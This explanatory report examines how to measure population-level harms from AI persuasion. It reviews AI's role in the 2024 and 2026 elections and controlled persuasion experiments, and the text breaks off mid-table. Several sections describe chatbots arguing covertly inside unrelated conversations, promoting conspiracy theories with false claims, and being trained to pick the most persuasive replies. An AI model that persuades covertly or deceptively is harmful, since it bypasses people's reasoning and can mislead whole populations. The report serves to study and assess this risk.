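# Why population-level harms from AI persuasion are hard to measure, and which evaluation designs could work

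## What would count as a population-level harm from AI persuasion?

AI persuasion is the use of AI systems, mostly chatbots, to change what people believe or do. Developers now test some of their models for it before release, and the European Union counts one form of it among the major risks of advanced AI. The main concern is scale. A few companies run the chatbots that millions of people consult, so a change in how those chatbots argue could in principle shift opinion across a country.

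The evidence on whether this happens looks contradictory. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found that one conversation with a chatbot that argued openly against a participant's view of universal basic income (a regular, unconditional payment to everyone) shifted support by 21 percentage points. But researchers who reviewed real elections found little or no effect of AI on the results.

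Both can be true because they concern different quantities. The 21 points are a per-conversation effect, the average change in people who had a persuasive conversation, and most of the population may never have had one. An election result depends on the population-level effect, which is the change in a whole population's beliefs, votes or behaviour compared with what would have happened without the AI persuasion.

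### Persuasion, manipulation and harm

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion openly uses facts and reasons, and succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation bypasses or weakens the person's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, the deliberate creation of a false belief, is a type of manipulation. Coercion is a separate category because it works by forcibly restricting a person's options.

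Philosophers disagree about what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three groups, which treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure. One influential account equates manipulation with hidden influence, but people commonly call nagging and guilt trips manipulative even though they are hard to miss. The disagreement matters for covert persuasion, in which a chatbot slips arguments into conversations about something else, rather than overt persuasion, in which the conversation is openly about changing the person's mind. A chatbot that slips in only accurate arguments is manipulative if hidden influence is enough, but may not be if manipulation requires a falsehood or an exploited bias.

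Akbulut and colleagues at DeepMind also distinguish two kinds of harm from manipulation. The attempt itself is a process harm because it fails to respect the person's capacity to decide. An outcome harm occurs only if the attempt works and the new belief or action is bad for the person. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI (GPAI), instead defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion" of what people believe or do, aimed either at very large numbers of people or at the few who make high-stakes decisions. A manipulative chat with one ordinary user falls outside this definition, but Akbulut and colleagues would count it as a process harm.

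On any of these views, a population-level harm requires a population-level effect and a reason to call that effect bad: the influence misled people or bypassed their reasoning, or it left them or their institutions worse off. The size of the effect is not such a reason. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a chatbot argue for or against it. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief fell by 12.1 points when the chatbot argued against the theory and rose by 13.6 when it argued for it. The participants' own judgement was not much help in telling the correction from the deception either: they rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger, and the two chatbots as about equally unbiased.

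When the researchers instructed a chatbot to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. Much of its ability to mislead had apparently come from false claims, which an evaluator can find by checking transcripts but not from an opinion scale.

### Three kinds of harm

The most familiar case is a changed collective decision, such as the result of an election or referendum. A small average effect can change the result if the vote is close. If 0.2% of voters switch from the leading candidate to the runner-up, the margin shrinks by 0.4 percentage points, which would reverse a 0.3-point lead but not a 10-point one. Only the net shift by polling day matters, so persuasion that moved equal numbers of voters in each direction would not change the result.

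Unlike an election result, a slow change in shared conditions, such as trust in institutions or the diversity of opinion, is not decided on a particular day. *The Paradox of Small Effects* (Cunningham, 2023) gives the best argument for taking such changes seriously. High-quality studies tend to find that media and peers barely change attitudes, yet attitudes to religion, race or family size differ hugely between places and periods, and Cunningham thinks neither genes nor economic circumstances can account for that. Cunningham proposes that each influence is small but there are very many of them. One campaign advertisement is a tiny share of a lifetime's exposure to politics, so its small effect is weak evidence about the effect of the whole. The argument relies on ruling out other explanations, and nobody measured the combined effect. It does show that a small effect from one conversation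 with an AI does not rule out a large effect from years of conversations.

Whether such effects add up is an empirical question. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) note in *Dynamic Persuasion* that researchers have generally accepted both that the effects of partisan media fade quickly after one exposure and that they accumulate over many. A further difficulty is that diversity of opinion can shrink while the average stays the same. If half a population scores 30 on an opinion scale and half scores 70, and chatbots move everyone to 50, the average is 50 both before and after.

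Another kind of harm is severe but affects only a few people. In the conspiracy experiment, the average rise was 13.6 points, but 7% of the participants moved by 40 points or more. In a follow-up, one person began 49% confident that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour and ended the conversation 99% confident. A corrective conversation then brought this down to 10%. Such cases have almost no effect on a population average. Suppose persuasion moved one person in 100,000 by the full 100 points and nobody else. The average change would be 0.001 points, which no survey could detect, but in a country of 100 million it would represent 1,000 people. The high-stakes decision-makers mentioned in the Code are a similar case, since misleading one minister could do great damage without noticeably changing any average.

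### What a randomised experiment compares

Most of the evidence on persuasion comes from randomised experiments. Researchers randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which gets the treatment (here, a persuasive conversation), or a control group, which gets something else, and compare the groups' average answers afterwards. Because assignment is random, the groups should differ only because of the treatment and chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance would plausibly produce. A comparison between people who chose to discuss politics with a chatbot and people who didn't would not isolate the chatbot's effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

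*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments of this kind, run in the days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and after the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants were Americans who already suspected a conspiracy. Some talked to a chatbot that argued against their theory, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to a chatbot about an unrelated topic. Belief in the theory, again measured from 0 to 100, ended about 7 points lower after the debunking conversation than after the unrelated one, and about 6 points lower than after the list of facts. The first difference measures the conversation's full effect, and the second measures what the conversation adds to the facts alone.

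Researchers often restate such results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers spread, so that they can compare studies with different scales. The conversion can mislead by making similar changes look different in size. In the Trump experiment, belief in the participant's own theory fell by 6.95 points relative to the unrelated chat, and agreement that there was some cover-up or conspiracy fell by 6.96 points. The first drop is 0.38 SD and the second is 0.27 SD, because answers to the question about a cover-up were more spread out.

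"Points" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to a shift along an attitude scale or a change in the percentage of people on one side. The open conversation about basic income moved attitudes by 0.36 SD, about half a point on a five-point scale, and moved the share of people taking the chatbot's side on a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. A modest shift along the scale can change that share a lot if many people start near the dividing line.

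A third group in the same experiment used a chatbot that argued covertly against their view for eight weeks. About 40% of them never encountered the topic. The intention-to-treat effect, which compares everyone assigned to that chatbot with everyone assigned to an ordinary one, was 0.034 SD. This includes people the treatment never reached. Assignment raised the share who encountered the intended argument by 51 percentage points, and dividing the effect by that increase gives about 0.068 SD for the people it did reach. Even among them, the covert chatbot had a far smaller effect than the single open conversation.

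### From one conversation to a whole population

The same arithmetic, extended to a country, gives an accounting identity:

**population-level effect = share exposed × per-conversation effect × share of the effect that lasts, less whatever opposing or displaced persuasion cancels**

Suppose 5% of voters have a persuasive conversation that moves them by 10 percentage points on average, and 40% of that change lasts until they vote. The average shift across all voters is then 0.05 × 10 × 0.4 = 0.2 percentage points, before accounting for shifts in opposite directions that cancel out. That is a fiftieth of the original 10-point effect, which would be unmistakable in an experiment.

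The 5% and the 10 points are made up, but 40% is a reasonable figure for a month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025). Chen, Kalla and colleagues found that a conversation raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 some weeks later, so close to 40% of the effect remained (*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, 2025). But 57% of the effect remained on their broader index of three questions, so the share that lasts depends on the outcome measured, even within one experiment.

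The effects of AI persuasion can cancel out in two ways. Rival campaigns may run chatbots that argue in opposite directions, or AI conversations may replace persuasion that would have happened anyway. Chen and colleagues found a chatbot and a three-minute video of a teacher about equally persuasive. If a campaign replaced the video with the chatbot and reached the same people, the conversations would still change minds, but the population-level effect would be roughly zero.

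Chen and colleagues also did a version of this calculation with real inputs. They paid for an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw it, 73 had a conversation in which they replied at least twice. At that rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If those conversations had a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, they would produce about 57,000 votes, equal to about 0.04% of the people who saw the advertisement.

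Exposure accounted for most of the reduction in that example, and this is probably typical. According to the essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as ordinary content, whereas the most persuasive messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. If so, an evaluator who measures only the effect per conversation leaves out exposure, which varies more.

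However, multiplying terms taken from different studies would be a mistake. The identity holds when every term describes the same people, and people who choose to have persuasive conversations may differ from those whom researchers pay to have them. The political scientist John Zaller gave the classic account of why in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A person must first receive a message, which for Zaller means both encountering it and taking it in, and must then accept it. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at spotting and rejecting the ones that conflict with their existing views. Attention to politics therefore tends to raise the share exposed and lower the per-conversation effect.

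This can change the answer considerably. Suppose the 5% of voters who would talk politics with a chatbot unprompted are committed partisans. A conversation moves them by 4 points, but would move everyone else by a little over 10. An experiment on a random sample of voters would find an average effect of 10 points, and the multiplication would again give 0.2, but the true figure is 0.05 × 4 × 0.4 = 0.08.

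Heavy users could also be easier to persuade, if the people who talk to chatbots most are the ones who trust them most. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had somewhat larger effects among the heaviest users of their chatbot, although most of the differences between subgroups were too uncertain to distinguish from chance. They also found that people whose chatbot had been arguing covertly were less willing to keep using it, so a company that pushed harder in each conversation might end up with fewer conversations.

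## What did researchers find about AI's influence on the 2024 elections?

Researchers who reviewed the 2024 elections found AI-generated content in many countries, usually in small amounts, and no good evidence that it changed a national result. They mostly counted content, and none of the main reviews estimated how many votes it changed. They based their conclusions about its effect on how little of it they found and on older research into political campaigns.

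### The forecasts

In October 2023 Nancy Gibbs, the director of a media research centre at Harvard, said that history would remember 2024 as the first AI election (Harvard Magazine, 2023). In January 2024 the World Economic Forum called misinformation and disinformation the most severe short-term risk facing the world, and said that AI was amplifying it (quoted in Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Knight First Amendment Institute). *Don't Panic (Yet)*, a review by Simon and Altay (2025), cites a survey of AI researchers in which 79% were significantly or extremely concerned about large-scale manipulation of public opinion.

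Some people expected much less. Simon and Altay had been sceptical since 2023, and Kapoor and Narayanan had pointed out that AI makes false content cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. Both pairs later wrote reviews that found they had been right. Their earlier scepticism is relevant when the evidence is thin and the conclusion depends on how one interprets it, though it is no reason to dismiss the reviews.

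The best-known forecasts were about fake content, such as large amounts of machine-written falsehoods or deepfakes (AI-made recordings or images of real people doing or saying things they never did). Reviewers therefore looked mainly for fakes. A private conversation with a persuasive chatbot leaves no public post for them to find.

### What the reviews counted

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, published reports throughout 2024. The first found AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. For later elections, the institute counted confirmed viral cases of AI-generated disinformation. It found 16 in the UK general election and 11 in the European Parliament and French elections combined, according to Simon and Altay.

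The institute found much more in the United States, though it still called the volume moderate. It also tracked how three prominent American deepfakes spread. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm that summarised the work, reports that the ten most influential accounts sharing a fake Kamala Harris video all belonged to prominent right-leaning figures, and none appeared to be bots. The video's reach peaked after Elon Musk reposted it.

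In January 2025 Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told a UK parliamentary committee that the research had found no conclusive evidence that AI had a meaningful effect on any 2024 election result. Stockwell's reasons were that there was little AI-made disinformation compared with other kinds, and that the people who consumed it often agreed with it already. Both make a large effect less likely, but neither is an estimate of the effect. Gilbert + Tobin mention a survey in which 48% of American respondents felt that political deepfakes had influenced their choice of candidate. That isn't an estimate of the effect either, because the survey had no comparison group and people often misjudge what influenced them.

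Kapoor and Narayanan examined whether AI had made deception easier. They reviewed all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in the 2024 elections and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. For instance, one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to read out typed messages. For each of the other 39, they estimated that a similar fake would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. They also cite a count of American election misinformation in which "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or selectively cut video, were seven times as common as AI-made content. So AI apparently added little to what a motivated person could already fake. The analysis did not address how many votes either kind of fake changed.

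Simon and Altay gathered estimates from many countries of how much election misinformation came from AI:

| Where | What researchers or fact-checkers examined | Share that was AI-made |
| --- | --- | --- |
| India | 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages | about 1% |
| Bangladesh | content that professional fact-checkers reviewed | 1.9% |
| United States | misinformation that the News Literacy Project recorded | about 6% |
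| Meta's platforms, worldwide | fact-checked misinformation | under 1% |
| Several countries | 1,695 fact-checks by Logically Facts | 1.35% |

The Indian figure is probably the most informative. The researchers started from two million WhatsApp messages and examined the ones that had spread widely, whereas the other figures depend on what fact-checkers noticed and chose to check. Even so, AI content's share of items can differ greatly from its share of attention. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, found that unlabelled posts of one fake video, in which Joe Biden appeared to swear after leaving the presidential race, had over 28 million views on X alone, yet the video counts as one item in a database. Those views measure exposure, and they include people who watched the video because it was funny.

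A team at New York University tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI in American political communication, and after months of work had 71 examples (Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta, 2025, *When it comes to understanding AI’s impact on elections*). The team asked political consultants for material but received very little, perhaps because voters dislike the use of AI in campaigns. They then looked through Google's and Meta's public ad libraries by hand for a small grey line that read "digitally created", because the platforms left this information out of the data that researchers could download and nobody could search for it. Three other trackers also had fewer than 100 examples each. A broader one at Purdue University, which included posts by ordinary users, had just under 500 going back to 2017.

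Brennen and colleagues concluded that there was too little data to say what AI had done in the elections. They thought it as rash to call 2024 "the AI election that wasn't" as it had been to predict disaster. Simon and Altay cite the same work for its observation that campaigns did not use AI widely to deceive voters. The team did observe this, but said its collection was nowhere near representative.

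In ISD's *Disconnected from reality*, Jacobs, Meyer and Frances-Wright (2024) studied confusion about which content was authentic. They coded a random sample of 300 posts on X, YouTube and Reddit that discussed the American election and mentioned AI. Users misjudged authenticity in 52% of cases, and they more often called real content fake than the reverse. This confusion is a different harm from a changed vote, and is closer to the slow loss of shared conditions such as trust. However, the sample included only people who were already posting about AI and the election, so the 52% does not describe voters in general. Some of those who dismissed a real photograph of a Harris rally as AI-made may also have wanted to score a political point without believing the claim.

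Stockwell reports other harms that would not appear in vote counts, including deepfake pornography of female British politicians, which could discourage women from standing for office.

### Slovakia, New Hampshire and Romania

People who think that AI has already changed an election usually point to Slovakia. Two days before the parliamentary election of September 2023, a fake audio recording spread online. In it, the leader of the main liberal, pro-European party appeared to discuss rigging the vote. The party finished about five percentage points behind the party of Robert Fico, who favours closer ties with Russia. The recording could have decided which party came first only if, within two days, it moved about 2.5% of voters directly from one party to the other or drove about 5% away from the liberals.

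Nobody measured whether the recording changed any votes. Simon and Altay think distrust of institutions and existing pro-Russian sentiment explain both the result and the recording's popularity, and they quote two researchers, Nadal and Jančárik, who call the deepfake explanation "reductive". Those conditions explain why Fico could win, but they don't rule out that the recording added a little to his lead.

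In January 2024, New Hampshire voters received a phone call in which a clone of Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's presidential primary. According to PolitiFact, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. The political consultant who ordered it faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges, although a jury acquitted the consultant in 2025. The state's attorney general estimated that between 5,000 and 25,000 calls went out. Biden won the primary, so the calls did not change the winner. They may have kept some people at home, but no one estimated how many. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that many recipients believed the president was calling them himself, and they note that a voice impersonator could have made the same recording.

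Romania is the only one of these countries where a court annulled the vote. Călin Georgescu, a hard-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of the presidential election in November 2024 with about 23%. On 6 December, two days before the runoff, the Constitutional Court cancelled the whole election. After seeing newly declassified intelligence reports, it found that irregularities had tainted the entire process. It cited the opaque use of digital technologies and AI to manipulate voters and favour one candidate, and campaign money from undeclared sources.

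The role of AI was much less clear than that wording suggests. The ruling did not identify an AI-made message or tool that had misled voters. The intelligence reports mostly described thousands of coordinated TikTok accounts, payments to influencers and special treatment of Georgescu's videos on the platform. A recommendation system like TikTok's is AI in a broad sense, but it selects videos that people have made rather than generating arguments or holding a conversation.

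The court ruled on whether the process had been fair and did not estimate how many votes the campaign had changed. Georgescu's rise from under 10% in the polls to 23% of the vote does not measure the campaign's effect, because the polls may have been wrong and do not show how he would have done without the TikTok campaign. In the May 2025 rerun, from which the authorities barred Georgescu, another hard-right candidate, George Simion, took about 41% in the first round before losing the runoff. That suggests that much of the support did not depend on the previous autumn's TikTok campaign, although anger at the annulment may have added to it.

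Still, fewer than 3,000 of more than nine million votes, or about 0.03%, separated second place from third, and only the top two candidates advanced to the runoff. An effect of that size could have changed who faced Georgescu, and no study would have detected it.

### Why campaign persuasion is usually weak

Besides citing counts of AI content, Simon and Altay argue that changing votes on a large scale is difficult with any tool. Most people pay little attention to politics, and those who do have party loyalties that often go back to their youth. A new message also has to compete with everything else on a voter's screen. False content mainly reaches people who look for it because they already agree with it, so producing more of it or improving it does little to persuade anyone.

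Field experiments provide strong evidence that campaigns usually have little effect on people's choice of candidate in American general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 experiments in which researchers randomly chose which voters a real campaign contacted and compared them with voters it left alone. The average effect in general elections was zero in both the 40 earlier studies and the nine new ones. However, campaigns could persuade people long before election day, though the effect faded. They could also persuade voters when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find the voters who would care.

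Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck tested whether an average effect of zero hides large effects in opposite directions, using television-style advertisements from the 2016 presidential race. In 59 experiments, they showed 49 advertisements to random subsets of about 34,000 people. The average advertisement moved a candidate's favourability by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved voting intentions by about 0.7 percentage points, too little to distinguish from zero. The effects were similarly small for attacks and positive messages, for Democrats and Republicans, and in battleground states and elsewhere. The researchers found no sign of a message or audience for which advertising worked especially well.

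Those participants saw one or two advertisements, so their results don't rule out Cunningham's suggestion that many small influences add up. Simon and Altay respond by citing a much longer experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues (2023). In the 2020 presidential race, a campaign against Donald Trump showed about 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months. Average turnout did not change, but turnout rose by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump.

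This is good evidence that hundreds of advertisements have no large cumulative effect on turnout. But the experiment measured only turnout, because American public records show who voted, not whom they voted for. In another large experiment, which also asked about opinions, Allcott and colleagues (2025) removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election. They found no effect on how people felt about the candidates, on polarisation or on turnout.

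Sceptics can therefore reasonably start by assuming that an AI-made campaign advertisement does about as little as any other. That assumption is weaker for local races, primaries and referendums, because most of this research concerns American general elections, where voters know the parties and both sides have already spent heavily. Voters in these other contests have less information to guide them, and Stockwell notes that fewer fact-checkers watch smaller contests. The assumption is also weaker for chatbots, because asking one for advice is very different from seeing an advertisement while trying to skip it.

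Simon and Altay accept that chatbots are persuasive in experiments, but they argue that researchers paid the participants to take part, and that people outside a study can simply avoid a chatbot they disagree with. They also compare AI companions, to which some users become attached, with spouses. Couples tend to agree about politics mainly because people choose partners who think as they do, and there is limited evidence that either partner then persuades the other. Since years of marriage rarely change a person's vote, they doubt that a chatbot would.

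The comparison with spouses is reasonable but inconclusive. A chatbot can produce new facts on any subject the user raises, whereas people have usually heard their spouse's political arguments before. One widely used model could also move millions of people in the same direction, even if each moved only slightly, while spouses' influence on each other mostly cancels out across the population. Simon and Altay acknowledge that a company tilting its own system for political reasons "cannot be ruled out", though they expect that people would notice all but the subtlest attempts.

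### What the counts could have missed

A count of known incidents is a minimum, because people report a fake when they recognise it as one, and more convincing fakes are less likely to enter a database. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that their total of 78 could mean that deepfakes were rare or that the database had many gaps, though they note that other trackers had similar totals.

Text is particularly easy to miss. Linvill and Warren (2024), in *Digital Yard Signs*, uncovered a network of at least 686 accounts on X that used language models to write replies to real users' posts about American elections. Each reply looked like an ordinary conservative's opinion. A database of deepfake videos would not include these replies, and a similar network could be running unnoticed now. But content that reaches very large audiences is hard to hide, and replies from obscure accounts usually have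 few readers. The counts therefore probably missed a large amount of content, but fewer people saw it than saw the content that was counted.

That argument does not apply to conversations with chatbots, which can be numerous and completely private. In 2024 researchers studied what chatbots said rather than how voters responded. Fortune (2025) reported that a team led by Sarah Cen asked a dozen leading models 12,000 election questions almost every day during the American campaign and collected more than 16 million answers. Data like these can show whether a model's answers lean one way, but not whether they influenced voters. Exposure was probably low at the time. Simon and Altay cite a survey of several countries in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and information about politics.

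Because exposure was low and the tools were limited, findings from 2024 may also not hold for later elections. CETaS, the security centre that produced the Turing Institute's reports, wrote in November 2025 that the tools had evolved rapidly since 2024. It described more sophisticated disinformation in the 2025 elections, attempts to depress turnout, and attacks that plant false material where chatbots will pick it up. These are again reports of use rather than measured effects on voters. Better tools will not necessarily persuade more people if the main obstacle is getting their attention, as Simon and Altay believe.

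Campaigns had other reasons to hold back besides the quality of the tools. According to *Generative Propaganda* (2025), influencers and political consultants tended to make their use of AI obvious, or use it for promotion, because hidden deception carried legal and reputational risks. If so, the scarcity of deceptive fakes in 2024 partly reflected incentives, which can change faster than voters do. Those risks also matter much less to an anonymous foreign operation than to a consultant with a business to protect.

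Simon and Altay's conclusion allows for most of this. They say the evidence rules out strong, measurable effects but not subtler ones, which are harder to detect. Ruling out strong effects assumes that a large swing would have shown up in polls or voting patterns even with poor data. That is plausible for a swing of ten points but much less so for one of half a point.

### The 2026 midterms

American campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the November 2026 midterm elections, over 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to Deck (2026), *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*. About 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups.

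*We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) appeared in early October, and tracked spending had reached $137 million by the middle of the month. By then the Wesleyan Media Project, an academic group that tracks political advertising, had found 220 ads made at least partly with AI, according to Greenwood (2026) in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*. More than 70% of AI campaign videos did not disclose the use of AI, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*.

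All of these figures measure how much AI was used. Brennen and colleagues found AI-made advertisements hard to identify in 2024, so some of the growth since then may reflect better tracking. The spending total is also a poor guide to AI's effect. It includes advertisements in which AI supplied only part of the material. Without AI, many of the campaigns would presumably have bought ordinary advertisements, so AI may have added little even if the advertisements won some votes.

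*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported that millions of Americans were asking chatbots for election information, and that the chatbots were getting facts about voting wrong and recommending candidates. This does not show whether using chatbots changed how anyone voted.

A research team that includes Adam Berinsky, a political scientist who worked on *Dynamic Persuasion*, also studied how chatbots answered election questions in 2026. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the answers could vary with the user, but the team said it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias. Even clear evidence of bias in the answers voters read would not show how they voted.

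Estimates of effects usually take much longer to produce than counts. The two large experiments on social media advertising in the 2020 election appeared in 2023 and 2025.

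## How persuasive are AI models in controlled tests, and what do those tests measure?

In controlled tests, a conversation of roughly ten minutes with a recent chatbot moves people's views on a policy by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. Views of well-known presidential candidates move much less. Chatbots have been more persuasive than campaign videos, champion debaters and professional canvassers in these tests, although most of the change fades within months. All these results measure the effect of a single conversation on people who had agreed to take part in a study.

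### The standard experiment

The three experiments in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* follow the usual design. The researchers recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a political opinion and rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigned them either to talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for a particular position or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted seven exchanges and nine minutes on average. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again, and the effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings. In the first experiment, the researchers also contacted participants a month later.

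A chatbot can look more persuasive than it is if the participants who most dislike its arguments drop out. In this study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there was some sign that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers reran the analysis assuming that none of the dropouts had changed their minds.

The choice of control group also affects the result. In the debunking experiments, the effect was larger when the control group had an unrelated chat than when it got a list of facts. Some researchers use no neutral group. They give half the participants a chatbot that argues for one side and the other half a chatbot that argues for the opposite side, then report the gap between the halves, which is roughly the sum of the two chatbots' effects.

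### Presidential candidates and a ballot measure

The best-known election experiments used chatbots that argued for opposing candidates. Before the 2024 election, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump). Each participant then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for one of the candidates. Afterwards, the average positions of the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbot groups were 2.9 points apart. If the two chatbots were equally effective, each moved people by about 1.5 points.

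The effects were more than three times as large in Canada and Poland. According to Science in Poland, the Canadian experiment ran in the week before the April 2025 federal election, and the Polish one in the two weeks before the presidential election that May. The gap between chatbots promoting opposing candidates was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. When the researchers told the chatbots not to use facts or evidence, the gap fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. Vargiu and Nai (2025) note in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that most of the chatbots' claims were accurate, but that chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims across countries and models.

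Lin and colleagues also tested how well chatbots could persuade people about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. Among the 193 participants without an extreme view on it, those who talked to a chatbot arguing for "yes" and those who talked to one arguing for "no" ended up 22.7 points apart.

The most likely reason for these differences is how settled people's opinions were beforehand. In the American presidential experiment, a statistical model based on each person's earlier answer and assigned chatbot explained 94% of the variation in final answers, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. Most Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, but probably few had thought much about psychedelics policy. A persuasive chatbot is therefore probably a greater risk in a referendum than in an American presidential race.

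### What makes a model more persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* compared 19 models on 707 issues to find out what makes some chatbots more persuasive than others. Larger models were slightly more persuasive, with a gain of about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text, could matter more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers believed to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

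The researchers also trained models to persuade, using 56,283 conversations to teach a second model to predict which reply would change a person's mind the most. At each turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 candidate replies, and the software sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that this added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for two of Meta's openly available Llama models. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger commercial model. Anyone can download and modify such a model, so safeguards on the leading companies' chatbots would not prevent this kind of training. Tailoring the arguments to the individual, which many people have feared most, added only 0.4 points.

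A chatbot's instructions also affected how persuasive it was. Chatbots told to supply facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for those told simply to be as persuasive as possible. But the instructions to use facts and evidence also made chatbots less accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of its claims were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate.

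It is less clear whether the false claims contributed to the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this was a weak test because its share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. In the conspiracy experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, restricting a chatbot to accurate arguments made it about two thirds less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory. The two results are compatible because there are plenty of true points to make on either side of an ordinary policy question, but not many in favour of a false conspiracy theory.

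The researchers estimated that a chatbot with the best model, instructions and training could move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. About 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that neither interaction with the AI nor customised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message. By contrast, in the much larger *Levers* experiments, GPT-4o moved people's views by about 9 points in a chat and 6.1 with a 200-word text.

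The advantage of factual instructions also depends on the model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave the same instructions to newer chatbots. The instructions made Anthropic's Claude more persuasive, but OpenAI's GPT-5 shifted support by 11 percentage points with them and by 20 when told only to persuade. Testing GPT-5 only with the instructions that had worked best on older models would have missed nearly half of its effect.

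### Chatbots against advertisements and experts

Claims that chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements are often based on comparisons between separate studies. For example, Science in Poland reported that chatbots' effects in the election experiments were about four times those of advertising in the 2016 and 2020 campaigns. But the advertising figures came from studies with different participants, years and procedures.

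Chen and colleagues compared a video with chatbots in an August 2025 experiment. Some participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower college fees that state residents pay. Others talked to one of four chatbots making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The advocate's video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3 points.

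The team planned the same comparison for the minimum wage, but a technical fault left the video blank. They instead took the video's effect from their earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave an estimate of 5.9 points for the video, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots, but it is weaker evidence, as are other comparisons across studies. Even the immigration experiment compared a video of a minute or less with a conversation of seven exchanges, in which the chatbot typically wrote about 600 words. The conversation had a larger effect on the people who completed it, but the experiment didn't measure what a campaign would have to pay to get each person to take part.

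In a second experiment in November 2025, each participant talked to a chatbot that argued against their existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Google's Gemini 3 (14.7) and xAI's Grok 4 (11.8).

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, set chatbots against people with proven skill. British participants rated a policy, had a text conversation with either a chatbot or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. A neutral chat served as the control. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots still won:

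| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
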